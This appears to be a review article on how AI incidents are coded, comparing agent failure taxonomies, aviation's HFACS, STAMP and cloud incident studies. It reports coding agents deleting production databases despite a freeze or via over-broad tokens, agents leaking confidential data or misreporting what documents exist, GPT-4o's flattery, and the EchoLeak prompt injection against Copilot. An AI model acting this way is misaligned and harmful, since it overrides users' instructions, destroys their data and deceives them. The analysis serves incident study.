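All 12 failure modes appear at both low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy more often changes the form of a failure than its category, though they concede that they derived the modes from mostly low-autonomy incidents. The definitions partly explain the sharpest contrast in the table. High autonomy means that the agent acts between user interactions, when people can seldom stop it.

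Two of the researchers developed the modes from a random sample of 200 incidents and revised them over more than 16 rounds. They then independently coded the same 139 incidents, a fifth of the corpus, and divided the other 556 between them, so most incidents had a single coder at this stage. On the 139 incidents they both coded, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear agent role. This is good agreement, but the two coders had written the definitions together, and a newcomer with only the codebook might agree with them less often.

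The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the corpus. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, roughly a quarter of those eligible. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes, which suggests that the list of modes is more complete than the incident counts.

### One deleted database under both schemes

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit ran destructive commands on a live system and deleted a company's production database. The company's founder, who was using the agent, had imposed a freeze on code and actions and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything.

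AIR codes the event as real harm by a semi-autonomous agent, because the agent issued several consequential commands without getting approval for each one, but within a task the user had delegated. Wang and colleagues use the same event as a high-autonomy example of insufficient control. The other entries below follow from the definitions in the two codebooks.

| Scheme | Field or mode | Code | Can a news report settle it? |
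|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | Realised harm | Yes | Yes |
| AIR | Causal role | The agent acted | Yes |
| AIR | Attack surface | Coding agent | Yes |
| AIR | Disclosure class and vector | Safety failure; autonomous action without an adversary | Probably, though logs could reveal hidden instructions from an attacker |
| AIR | Guardrail | An instruction to freeze changes | Partly, since only the system's settings would show whether a technical barrier existed |
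| AIR | Tool access | Unknown | No, it needs the agent's credentials and permissions |
| Wang and colleagues | Insufficient control | Applies | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Boundary violation | Applies | Yes, if the report includes the user's instructions |
| Wang and colleagues | No timely intervention | Unclear | No, it needs the timing of the commands and what the user could see |
| Wang and colleagues | No effective repair | Unclear | Only if a reporter follows up on whether anyone restored the data |

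A coder can fill in most of the fields about what happened from a news report, but the report gives much less evidence of why the freeze failed. The instruction may have dropped out of the text the model was processing, as can happen in a long session, or the model may have issued the commands even though the instruction was still there. Both count as insufficient control. An engineer would need to know which happened in order to improve the model, but blocking the agent's access to the production database would protect the database in either case.

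The agent's output afterwards included a statement that it had deleted the whole database "without permission" while the freeze was in force. A language model generated that statement after the event from the conversation so far, so it shows that the text available to the model mentioned the freeze by then, but it is poor evidence of what led to the deletion. A coder needs the log of commands and the text available to the model before each one. The framework for investigating agent incidents by Ezell and colleagues also includes activity logs among the evidence investigators need.

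A similar deletion at the company PocketOS in 2026 got a different code. Wang and colleagues use the case to illustrate "no timely intervention". An agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing routine work on a test system when it used an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed the deletion of production data, and the agent deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds. The public account of this case does include the permission that allowed the damage. The harm was much the same as in the Replit case, but PocketOS needed a token with narrower permissions, while Replit's user needed a freeze that the agent could not override.

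### Coding from the full trace

Researchers who run agents themselves can keep an execution trace, a log of a run's messages, tool calls and results. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from 150 traces of systems in which several language-model agents work together. Such traces commonly exceed 15,000 lines. MAST sorts 14 failure modes into three groups.

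| Group | Failure mode | What the coder looks for |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobey task specification | An agent ignores the task's requirements |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role |
| | Step repetition | An agent repeats finished work |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses earlier context |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise when to stop |
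| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts for no good reason |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds despite unclear instructions |
| | Task derailment | An agent drifts away from the task |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not share something relevant |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another one sent |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its stated reasoning |
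| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly |
| | Incorrect verification | A check approves a wrong result |

Three annotators independently coded 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high but comes from a small sample. The researchers then had a language model code many more traces, with a kappa of 0.77 against human experts. The published dataset contains over 1,600 annotated traces, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* shows whether each failure mode was marked present or absent in 1,242 of them.

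Coders find it much harder to agree on where a failure began. Three annotators in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) marked the steps in each trace that they thought had caused the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three annotators, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. The annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) agreed unanimously on the responsible agent and the decisive step, but only after discussing the traces they were uncertain about. Even with a complete log of what happened at each step, coders can differ over which step caused the failure.

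Failures are harder to code without the agent's log. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models that judged failures from only the final response and the correct answer disagreed about the more specific causes. People who code incidents from news reports have similarly little information.

Researchers can also use traces to code the runs that succeeded. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) did this with MAST for three models. For Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones, so it is a fairly good sign of failure for that model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent. A coder who saw only that model's failures would probably call incorrect verification the main cause, although half of the successful runs had it too. Researchers cannot make this check with incident databases, which contain hardly any successes.

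Other researchers have since applied MAST in new settings. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, used it on agents that diagnose and repair computer systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, assigned one primary failure mode to each failed run and reported 87.5 per cent exact agreement. It also warns that several modes cannot occur unless agents exchange messages. A system whose agents rarely communicate will therefore have few communication failures, even if it performs badly.

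*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) separates four things that a single MAST code can mix together: who or what was responsible, the type of failure, the workflow stage and the capability involved. Engineers' records of live systems, such as the 150 incidents in *Compound AI System Reliability*, can provide similarly detailed evidence.

### When a completed task is still a failure

Cemri and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve the task's objective. By that definition, an agent that finished its task but also deleted a stranger's files would have succeeded. MAST also has no code for excessive permissions, so someone using it to code the Replit deletion could record that the agent disobeyed an instruction, but not that its permissions allowed the deletion.

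The definition causes more trouble when agents work for people with different interests. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies over 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own private files and instructions. In one scenario, agents for a client and a vendor negotiated compensation for a service outage. They filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the outage and scored 4 out of 10 for conduct.

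The researchers derived 20 failure modes, which cover finding other agents and delegating to them, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct. They assess each agent against the instructions of the person or organisation it represents, so the same act can be a failure for one agent and not for another. For example, an agent that withholds information in a price negotiation is acting loyally, but an agent that withholds information about a security breach it was supposed to report has failed.

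Coders may need more than the complete conversation between agents to assign these codes. Some agents reported that a document was "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. An honest mistake and a deliberate lie would produce the same message, so Shekkizhar and colleagues compared such claims with logs of what each agent could access and had done. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Their tagging was largely automatic, with people verifying the consequential tags, so they make claims about which failures occur, not how often.

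These findings come from staged scenarios. Wang and colleagues found no incident among their 695 in which agents acted for parties with conflicting interests, the situation they consider most likely to need a new failure mode.

### One label for a confirmed cause

Single-label coding works better when an experiment has already isolated the cause. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, studied skills, which are reusable packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They ran the same task with the same model and changed only the skill. If the agent failed with one skill but passed with another or with none, they had evidence that the skill caused the failure.

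In one pair of runs, the agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the suspect skill, it divided correctly but did not multiply by 100, so its values were 100 times too small. The comparison run got them right. The researchers also looked for skills that increased both the tokens and the time used by a successful run, with at least one of the two more than doubling.

| Outcome | Root cause | Cases |
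|---|---|---|
| Task failed (125) | The agent did part of the task wrongly or left it out | 86 |
| | The agent put the result in the wrong place | 24 |
| | The agent's software environment differed from the one used for checking | 13 |
| | The skill did not suit the task | 2 |
| Task passed at much higher cost (182) | The agent explored, built or checked more than it needed to | 114 |
| | The skill added text for the model to process | 46 |
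| | The agent had to install or repair other software | 22 |

Only two failures came from a plainly unsuitable skill. Most came from relevant skills whose examples or defaults the agent followed too closely.

A pair of runs can still be misleading because agents vary from one attempt to the next. If a skill makes no difference and the agent fails 30 per cent of its attempts at random, the run with the skill will fail and the run without it will pass in 21 per cent of pairs (0.3 × 0.7). Dong and colleagues therefore read through the runs and removed weak or duplicate cases, which reduced 665 candidates to 307. They assigned one root cause to each remaining case and settled the labels by consensus.

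If a skill both lengthened the text and added unnecessary steps, they coded the case by whichever raised the cost more. The labels depend partly on how the run ended. When a skill leads an agent to use incompatible software, the case counts as an environment mismatch if the task fails, but as dependency resolution if the agent repairs the software and passes. Counting how often skills cause software conflicts therefore requires looking in both halves of the table.

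## Can accident classification from aviation be applied to AI?

Dong and colleagues could trace an agent's failure to a faulty skill, but their labels do not cover who approved the skill or who should have checked it. Aviation investigators have a codebook for such questions, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, report that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 per cent of civil and military aviation accidents. They compare blaming the crew without looking further to telling patients that they are simply "sick".

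### Four levels of failure

Shappell and Wiegmann started from the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which pictures an organisation's defences as slices of cheese with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, the last mistakes before the accident, usually made by the people at the controls. Others are latent failures, such as a cut in the training budget, which may go unnoticed for a long time before they do damage.

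Reason did not specify what the holes are in everyday operations. Shappell and Wiegmann identified categories of holes from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, then refined them with other military and civilian data.

| Level | Category | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error | A practised action goes wrong through inattention, forgetting or poor technique |
| | Decision error | Somebody carries out a plan as intended, but the plan does not suit the situation |
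| | Perceptual error | Somebody responds wrongly to a misleading impression, such as a visual illusion |
| | Routine violation | Somebody habitually breaks a rule, and those in charge tolerate it |
| | Exceptional violation | Somebody breaks a rule in a way that is neither typical of them nor tolerated |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental state | A person is distracted, complacent or mentally tired, for example |
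| | Adverse physiological state | A person is ill, medicated or disoriented |
| | Physical or mental limitation | The task demands more than the person can do |
| | Crew resource mismanagement | People communicate or coordinate badly |
| | Personal readiness | Somebody arrives unfit for duty |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | A supervisor does not provide enough guidance, training or oversight |
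| | Planned inappropriate operations | A schedule or crew pairing puts people at unacceptable risk |
| | Failure to correct a known problem | A supervisor knows about a deficiency and lets it continue |
| | Supervisory violation | A supervisor wilfully disregards the rules |
| Organisational influences | Resource management | Managers allocate staff, money or equipment badly |
| | Organisational climate | The organisation's structure, policies or culture undermine safety |
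| | Operational process | Procedures, incentives or internal checks are inadequate |

Later versions have 19 categories, because they add the physical and the technological environment to the preconditions.

In 1972 an airliner crashed at night in the Florida Everglades while its crew were busy with a burnt-out indicator light. Somebody had accidentally disconnected the setting that held the plane's altitude, and nobody was watching the altitude. A coder would record the crew's fixation on the light as a skill-based error and their failure to divide the work as crew resource mismanagement. The second code leads to the remedy of training crews to keep one person flying the plane.

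The HFACS level depends on when and where something happened as well as on what it was. If a pilot breaks the rules on rest before a flight, the breach belongs under personal readiness rather than "unsafe acts", because it took place outside the cockpit and had no immediate consequences.

### The Tempe crash, level by level

The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash contains enough evidence for codes at all four levels.

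| Level | Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Violation, probably routine | The operator streamed a television show despite Uber's phone policy |
| Preconditions | Adverse mental state | She was distracted, and the NTSB cited automation complacency |
| | Technological environment | The software delayed braking without warning her, and Uber had switched off Volvo's safety systems |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | Uber seldom checked the video of its operators |
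| | Planned inappropriate operations | Uber had gone from two operators per car to one |
| | Failure to correct a known problem | Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy |
| Organisational influences | Resource management | The test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager |
| | Operational process | It had no formal safety plan, and its risk assessment was inadequate |
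| | Organisational climate | The NTSB attributed Uber's failures to an inadequate safety culture |

Six of the nine codes concern supervisors and managers. A technical label such as "specification" or "generalisation failure" would omit all six, and a better pedestrian detector would not have fixed any of them. Raji and colleagues deliberately excluded such failures from their taxonomy, calling them "infrastructural or environmental 'meta' failures". Their code for the crash, "missing safety features", therefore records that a safeguard was absent but not how Uber came to operate without it.

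Several of the nine codes are open to argument. A violation is routine only if those in charge tolerate it. Uber had a rule against phones and sometimes enforced it, but checked so rarely that operators could reasonably expect not to be caught. Catching 18 people was also a form of correction, so "failure to correct a known problem" is the weakest of the three supervision codes. Removing the second operator could be coded one level higher, as resource management, if senior executives ordered it to save money.

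The choice of precondition matters more. Marc Green argues that anyone watching an automated car will lose vigilance, which fits "physical or mental limitation" better than "adverse mental state". If Green is right, the job was beyond what a person can do, and replacing or disciplining the operator would not have helped.

HFACS is much less informative about the software. The discarded tracking history, the lack of any provision for jaywalkers and the one-second delay all fall under "technological environment", along with any other machine fault. The engineers' choices fit the definition of a decision error, but the engineers made them long before the crash. That makes the choices latent failures, and HFACS has no category for a designer's mistake. The original four levels also have no place for Arizona's weak oversight of testing. A version for the mining industry adds a fifth level for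 outside factors such as government, which would cover that oversight.

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) used public investigation reports to reanalyse the Tempe crash and sorted the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. This gives technology its own domain instead of treating it only as part of the operator's surroundings. The epistemic domain, which concerns knowledge, is also useful. Uber's managers could not know how often operators looked at their phones, because they seldom watched the video. An HFACS coder would classify this as inadequate supervision, which records that the managers neglected their duty but leaves out what they didn't know as a result.

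Macrae derived the domains from this one crash, so we should expect them to fit it well. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) later extended them to AI in healthcare and added ways organisations can counter each kind of risk. For counting incidents, HFACS still has the advantage that its categories are more narrowly defined and run in order from the operator at the controls up to senior management.

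### Do trained coders agree?

Researchers have tested the reliability of HFACS far more often than that of any scheme for AI incidents, but they disagree about the results. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Wiegmann and Shappell had created HFACS. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that only six of the 14 papers had specifically examined reliability, and that five of those six found HFACS unreliable.

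*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the largest tests of the system. The researchers asked 125 safety professionals, recruited from two-day training workshops, to classify 95 causes taken from real accidents. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 for the four levels but only 0.67 for the 19 categories, which is about the conventional minimum for tentative conclusions. Agreement was highest, at 0.82, for "physical environment" and "failure to correct a known problem". It was lowest for decision errors (0.46), followed by planned inappropriate operations (0.49), inadequate supervision (0.51) and supervisory violations (0.53). Two weeks later, 59 participants repeated the exercise and put an average of 78 per cent of the causes in the same category as before.

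This test was easier than real coding, because the researchers had already picked out the causes. O'Connor (2008), in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*, version of HFACS, had 123 naval aviators find the causes for themselves in an account of a real accident. The military version divides the categories into 147 "nanocodes", such as "checklist error" and "overconfidence". For each nanocode, O'Connor compared the spread of the aviators' yes-or-no answers with the spread expected from random answers. If a share *p* of them chose the code, the measure is approximately

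agreement = 1 − p(1 − p) ÷ 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

This measure is 0 when the aviators split evenly and 1 when they all give the same answer. O'Connor's threshold of 0.6 requires about 89 per cent of them to give the same answer. At least half of the aviators chose each of seven nanocodes for one accident and each of ten for another, but none of these 17 reached the threshold. The closest was inadequate command oversight, which 88 per cent chose. The aviators agreed much more on which nanocodes to reject, with 72 per cent of the rejected nanocodes in the first accident and 88 per cent in the second passing the threshold. A high average over all 147 nanocodes can therefore hide poor agreement on the few that explain the accident.

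Burnham reports that the Air Force stopped coding two classes of ground accident in October 2015 because the military version of HFACS was unreliable. Shappell replied in print that nanocodes are not part of HFACS, and that cutting their number would have been wiser than discarding the framework.

Agreement can also be low without nanocodes. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011) tested the ordinary categories on 14 incidents in military air traffic control. Agreement was only 36 per cent among four controllers and 35 per cent among three human factors specialists. When they had to agree only on the HFACS level, it rose to 65 and 56 per cent respectively. The coders had trained themselves from a workbook, which may have contributed to the low figures. Three trained analysts did better in *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery* (Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues), with a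 Cohen's kappa of about 0.64 at two hospital systems.

The weak results on supervision are the most worrying for AI incidents, because the main reason to borrow HFACS is that it covers supervisors and organisations. Three of its four supervision categories are among the five least reliable, and trained people disagreed about them even when they were given the cause in a sentence. A coder who has only a newspaper article should probably record the level and leave the category blank.

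### Can a model commit an unsafe act?

Investigators have used HFACS to classify accidents on railways and ships and in mines and operating theatres, but published samples of AI incidents coded with it are hard to find. Perhaps the nearest precedent, though people were still flying the aircraft, is Tvaryanas and Thompson's 2008 analysis of 95 mishaps and safety incidents with remotely piloted US military aircraft. They found four recurring pathways from latent to active failures, two of which involved errors in perceiving the situation.

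When software makes the last decision before the harm, a coder could treat the software's error as the unsafe act. Some HFACS distinctions still apply. For example, Shappell and Wiegmann class a visual illusion as a precondition and only the pilot's wrong response to it as a perceptual error. A coder could likewise treat a misleading advertisement on a bus as the precondition and a camera system's response to it as the error.

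Other distinctions do not apply well to AI. A violation is a "willful disregard" of the rules, and news reports could not show whether the Replit agent's breach of the freeze was willful. Fatigue and fitness for duty have no clear meaning for a model. The term "unsafe act" may also lead people to blame the model and pay less attention to the company that gave it access to the database.

The alternative is to reserve unsafe acts for people and code the model as part of the technological environment. This worked for Tempe, where an operator was at the wheel. It works less well for the PocketOS deletion, because no person acted just before the harm, which leaves the unsafe-act level empty. The coder could record the issuing of the access token there, but that mistake was a latent failure.

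*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) as an example of what AI investigators lack, but introduces new categories.

| Kind of factor | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools) | xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok, which then brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations |
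| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | A limit on requests stops a customer-service agent from seeing a user's past orders, so it gives generic advice |
| Cognitive | Errors in observation, understanding, decision-making or carrying out an action | A coding agent overlooks part of a program and plans a duplicate |

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are closest to the incident. Ezell and colleagues define a cognitive error as an observable flaw in an agent's output or behaviour, and say the term does not imply a human-like mental state. This definition avoids most of the problems with the term "unsafe act".

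It does not avoid all of it, as their main example shows. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that researchers discovered and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. The system factor was scaffolding that caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, and the contextual factor was the email itself. The leaked data would look the same whichever of two cognitive errors occurred. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden command from a genuine request, which would be an error of understanding, or it may have identified the command as malicious and complied anyway, which would be closer to an error of decision-making.

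Ezell and colleagues also accept that one fault can be both a system and a contextual factor. A badly specified reward, for example, is part of the system but also expresses the task. They advise investigators to choose whichever category best helps them find a remedy. That is sensible for a single investigation, but it makes statistics inconsistent, because two investigators who prefer different remedies will code the same fault differently.

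None of the three kinds of factor specifically covers supervisors or managers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI later suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this. Ezell and colleagues use the case to illustrate system factors. An HFACS coder would also ask who approved the release and what checks the company required first. A codebook for AI could use the three kinds of factor for the agent and the upper two levels of HFACS for the organisations behind it.

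### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues match each kind of factor to the records that could reveal it.

| Records | Examples | Factors they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The developer's standing instructions; logs from the scaffolding | System |
| | The user's requests; web pages and other outside information | Contextual |
| | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions; timestamps | All three |
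| System documentation and access | Design documents, change logs and code | System |
| | Exact settings, and access to the model for reconstructing the incident | All three |
| Tool information | Versions, permissions, errors and stored data | Contextual |

Companies may not keep these records for long. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Even a complete log may not be enough to identify a cognitive error, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

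Coding supervision and culture requires different evidence. Sidhu and colleagues list records of oversight structures, approval and escalation pathways, documented safeguards, and a company's assumptions about risk. Reporters rarely see any of these. The city's notice about the Toyooka bus, for example, would barely support a code at the level of unsafe acts and would not support any above it.

HFACS was developed in aviation, where, as Pittaras and McGregor point out, mandatory incident reports come with analytical findings. Even professional reports can contain little about the upper levels. Researchers who applied HFACS to 78 rail industry reports on minor incidents found that the reports concentrated on active failures. Coders who applied it to a database of news stories would probably find far more carelessness among users than among managers, regardless of what had actually happened.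 They should therefore mark the upper levels "unknown" unless a source describes them, since readers could take a blank to mean that management was sound.

Official reporting forms could supply some of the missing evidence. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD's proposed form distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors and includes human error and overreliance on the system. Under the European Commission's template, an initial report needs only a likely cause, and the definitive root cause goes in a final report.

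### Accidents without a list of causes

Some safety researchers object to any fixed list of causes. Sidney Dekker argued in 2001 that HFACS does not explain why an operator made an error and merely moves the error higher up the organisation. Like "pilot error", the label "inadequate supervision" does not explain why the person acted as they did, and the supervisor presumably had reasons too.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an alternative called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, accidents happen because a system's controls do not keep it within safe limits, which can happen even if every component works as designed. STAMP belongs to the field of system safety, which arose in aviation and aerospace in the 1950s. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, engineers had found that chains of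 events could no longer explain accidents in very complex systems. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the approach to AI by defining an AI system as a combination of technology, people and institutions.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the method for applying STAMP to an accident:

1. The analyst identifies the loss, the hazard behind it and the safety limits that the system should have respected.
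2. The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. For each controller, the analyst works out what it did, what it should have done and why its action made sense with the information it had.
4. The analyst looks for flaws that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes that weakened the controls.
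5. The analyst recommends changes to the structure.

In Tempe, the software controlled the brakes, the operator was supposed to control the software, Uber's managers controlled the operator, and the state was supposed to control Uber. Feedback was missing at two of these points. The software did not alert the operator when it began to delay braking, and the managers seldom watched the video of operators at work. The delay worked as Uber had designed it, but the design relied on the operator to act without a prompt. An HFACS coder would split this problem between "technological environment" and "adverse mental state" without recording how the two were connected.

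CAST produces explanations and control diagrams rather than codes, so analysts cannot count its results to find the most common failure. It also requires the kind of access that the NTSB had, so it would be of little use for the hundreds of incidents known only from the news. For the few with a full investigation, analysts could carry out CAST first and then assign HFACS codes from the result. Anyone who doubted a code such as "inadequate supervision" could then check which control or feedback had been missing.

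## How are integration and deployment errors coded from engineers' own records?

Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking in its test car because, according to the companies, the braking conflicted with Uber's own driving system. Such a conflict is an integration error, a fault in how the parts of a system fit together. A deployment error is a fault in putting a system into service or keeping it there, such as a wrong setting or too few computers.

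Outsiders know about the Tempe conflict because a government agency investigated a death. Companies that run AI services routinely deal with smaller integration and deployment errors, and they keep tickets (records that engineers or monitoring software open when something goes wrong), logs and post-mortems. An "incident" in these records is usually an outage or a drop in quality, whether or not it harmed anyone.

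### Three codes for each Microsoft incident

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) codes incidents in Microsoft services such as Azure OpenAI, through which customers use GPT models. Its general statistics draw on hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, but it codes only high-severity incidents with a detailed root-cause analysis and excludes false alarms. The paper reports only percentages because company policy kept the number of coded incidents secret.

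| Field | Category | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Degraded performance | 49.8% | A service or one of its functions is slow or unavailable |
| | Deployment failure | 35.7% | A model, its computing resources or a customer's fine-tuning job cannot be set up |
| | Invalid inference | 14.5% | The service returns a bad answer, or its content filter malfunctions |
| Root cause | Infrastructure | 27.2% | Hardware, network or storage faults |
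| | Configuration | 24.5% | Wrong, missing or conflicting settings |
| | Code bug | 21.5% | For example, software that accepts badly formatted data |
| | External usage | 14.1% | A customer uses the service incorrectly |
| | Operation error | 12.7% | Staff use expired credentials or outdated components, for example |
| Mitigation | Ad-hoc fix | 22.4% | Improvised steps, such as blocking one user |
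| | Self-recovery | 19.7% | The service recovers without help |
| | Rollback | 15.2% | Engineers return to an earlier version |
| | Configuration fix | 13.0% | Engineers change settings |
| | Infrastructure fix | 12.1% | Engineers add, restart or switch machines |
| | External fix | 10.0% | Customers or partners change something |
| | Code fix | 7.6% | Engineers correct or add code |

Separate fields for symptom and cause are useful because one symptom can have several causes. For instance, a faulty graphics chip can make a model produce gibberish. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* would classify gibberish as a development failure, which is a reasonable guess from the output alone. An engineer who can test the chip would code the same gibberish as an infrastructure fault.

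The mitigation field is a poor guide to an incident's cause. Even if every code fix corrected a code bug, engineers must have mitigated about two-thirds of the code-bug incidents in some other way. They would have done so because a rollback restores the service sooner than new code does. IBM's method of inferring a defect's origin from its repair would therefore work only if the person classifying the incident waited for the permanent repair and ignored the emergency measure.

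People reported 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents, and automatic monitors detected the rest. For Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to immature services and to monitors adapted from older products. The source of a report also affects the evidence about an incident's cause, because a customer who complains about a strange answer can't supply the list of errors that a monitor can. In one ticket, a monitor detected that more than 4 per cent of requests were failing and attached such a list, which showed that an application's secret keys had expired.

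### Very high agreement, with some help

Two of the researchers coded the incidents. They built the categories from a random 40 per cent of them, used another 20 per cent to look for missing categories, and measured their agreement on the remaining 40 per cent. Cohen's kappa was 0.921 for symptoms, 0.930 for root causes and 0.893 for mitigation.

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers repeated the process several times and kept the round with the best agreement. If their true agreement were 0.85 and chance moved each round's kappa by about 0.04 (one standard deviation), the best of five rounds would average about 0.90. Some of the improvement between rounds was presumably real, since the coders discussed their disagreements, but the published figures do not show how much.

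A second Microsoft team reached similar agreement with a simpler scheme. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, coded 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. They attributed 94 to the inference engine (the software that runs a trained model), 31 to infrastructure, 25 to model configuration and 6 to operations. Kappa was 0.89, but they measured it on only 31 incidents, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00.

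When several causes applied, the engineers chose the one mentioned first in the incident summary. Coders can follow this rule consistently, but the code then depends on the order in which the summary's writer mentioned the causes. The categories also mix causes with symptoms. Timeouts make up about 40 per cent of the inference-engine failures, but a timeout only means that an answer took too long. Under the other team's scheme, slowness is a symptom whose cause the coder still has to find.

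Engineers who code their own incidents do much worse. In *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues checked 1,241 Microsoft post-mortems and judged 29 per cent of the root-cause tags to be wrong. Tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers analyse root causes, and they had to choose tags from long lists with overlapping entries, such as "Network" and "Datacenter - Network". In a larger sample, about 20 per cent of the incidents had the tag "Other", and about 58 per cent had a tag containing that word.

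Even a correct tag may leave out most of the explanation. In one incident, a single customer sent a service 60 times the load it could handle, and the engineer chose the tag "Service – Load Threshold". Dogga and colleagues found that neither side had limited the customer's requests, that failed requests did not release the resources they had taken, and that no alarm had caught the early signs. The service's performance data were stored alongside the service, so the engineers lost access to them during the outage. The 2,051 incidents in the study averaged 3.6 contributing factors each, and over 75 per cent had more than one. Percentages based on a single root cause, including those of the other two Microsoft teams, therefore leave out other contributing factors in most incidents.

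### A failure that crosses a boundary

Many AI products combine a language model with other components. A retriever finds relevant documents, the model writes an answer from them, tools carry out actions, and an orchestrator decides what runs when. *Compound AI System Reliability* classifies failures in such systems by the boundary between components where they begin. Its 23 failure modes fall into five categories.

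| Category | Incidents | Most common mode |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | The search index is out of date or no longer matches the queries |
| Generation | 31 | The model hallucinates because its input contains irrelevant material |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holds up the rest of the system |
| Orchestration | 28 | The system repeats a failed step endlessly |
| Integration | 24 | A value changes type as it passes between components |

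One of the retrieval failures shows how hard it can be to locate the fault from outside:

1. A company's search system represented each document by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures the meaning of a text. It found documents by comparing their embeddings with the embedding of the user's query.
2. A scheduled job rebuilt the document embeddings with a new model. Nobody updated the component that encoded the queries, so the two sets of numbers no longer matched.
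3. The average similarity between queries and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned the usual number of documents, but they were irrelevant.
4. The language model wrote fluent answers based on these documents.
5. Nine days later, a user complained and the company investigated.

With the company's records, a coder can trace the fault to the rebuilding job. The user saw only wrong answers, so a coder relying on the user's account would code the incident as "hallucination" and might recommend a better language model, even though that model would have received the same irrelevant documents.

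However, the categories do not always follow the origin of the failure. The 12 hallucinations caused by irrelevant input count as generation failures, although the irrelevant material often came from the retriever. If it did in all 12 cases, coding by origin would raise retrieval failures from 38 to 50 and cut generation failures from 31 to 19. In another incident, a system spent $2,400 over a weekend repeating a request after a tool returned a malformed response. The paper codes this as an orchestration failure because the retry rules did not use increasingly long pauses between attempts or exclude this kind of error from retries. A coder looking for the earliest fault could attribute the failure to the tool instead.

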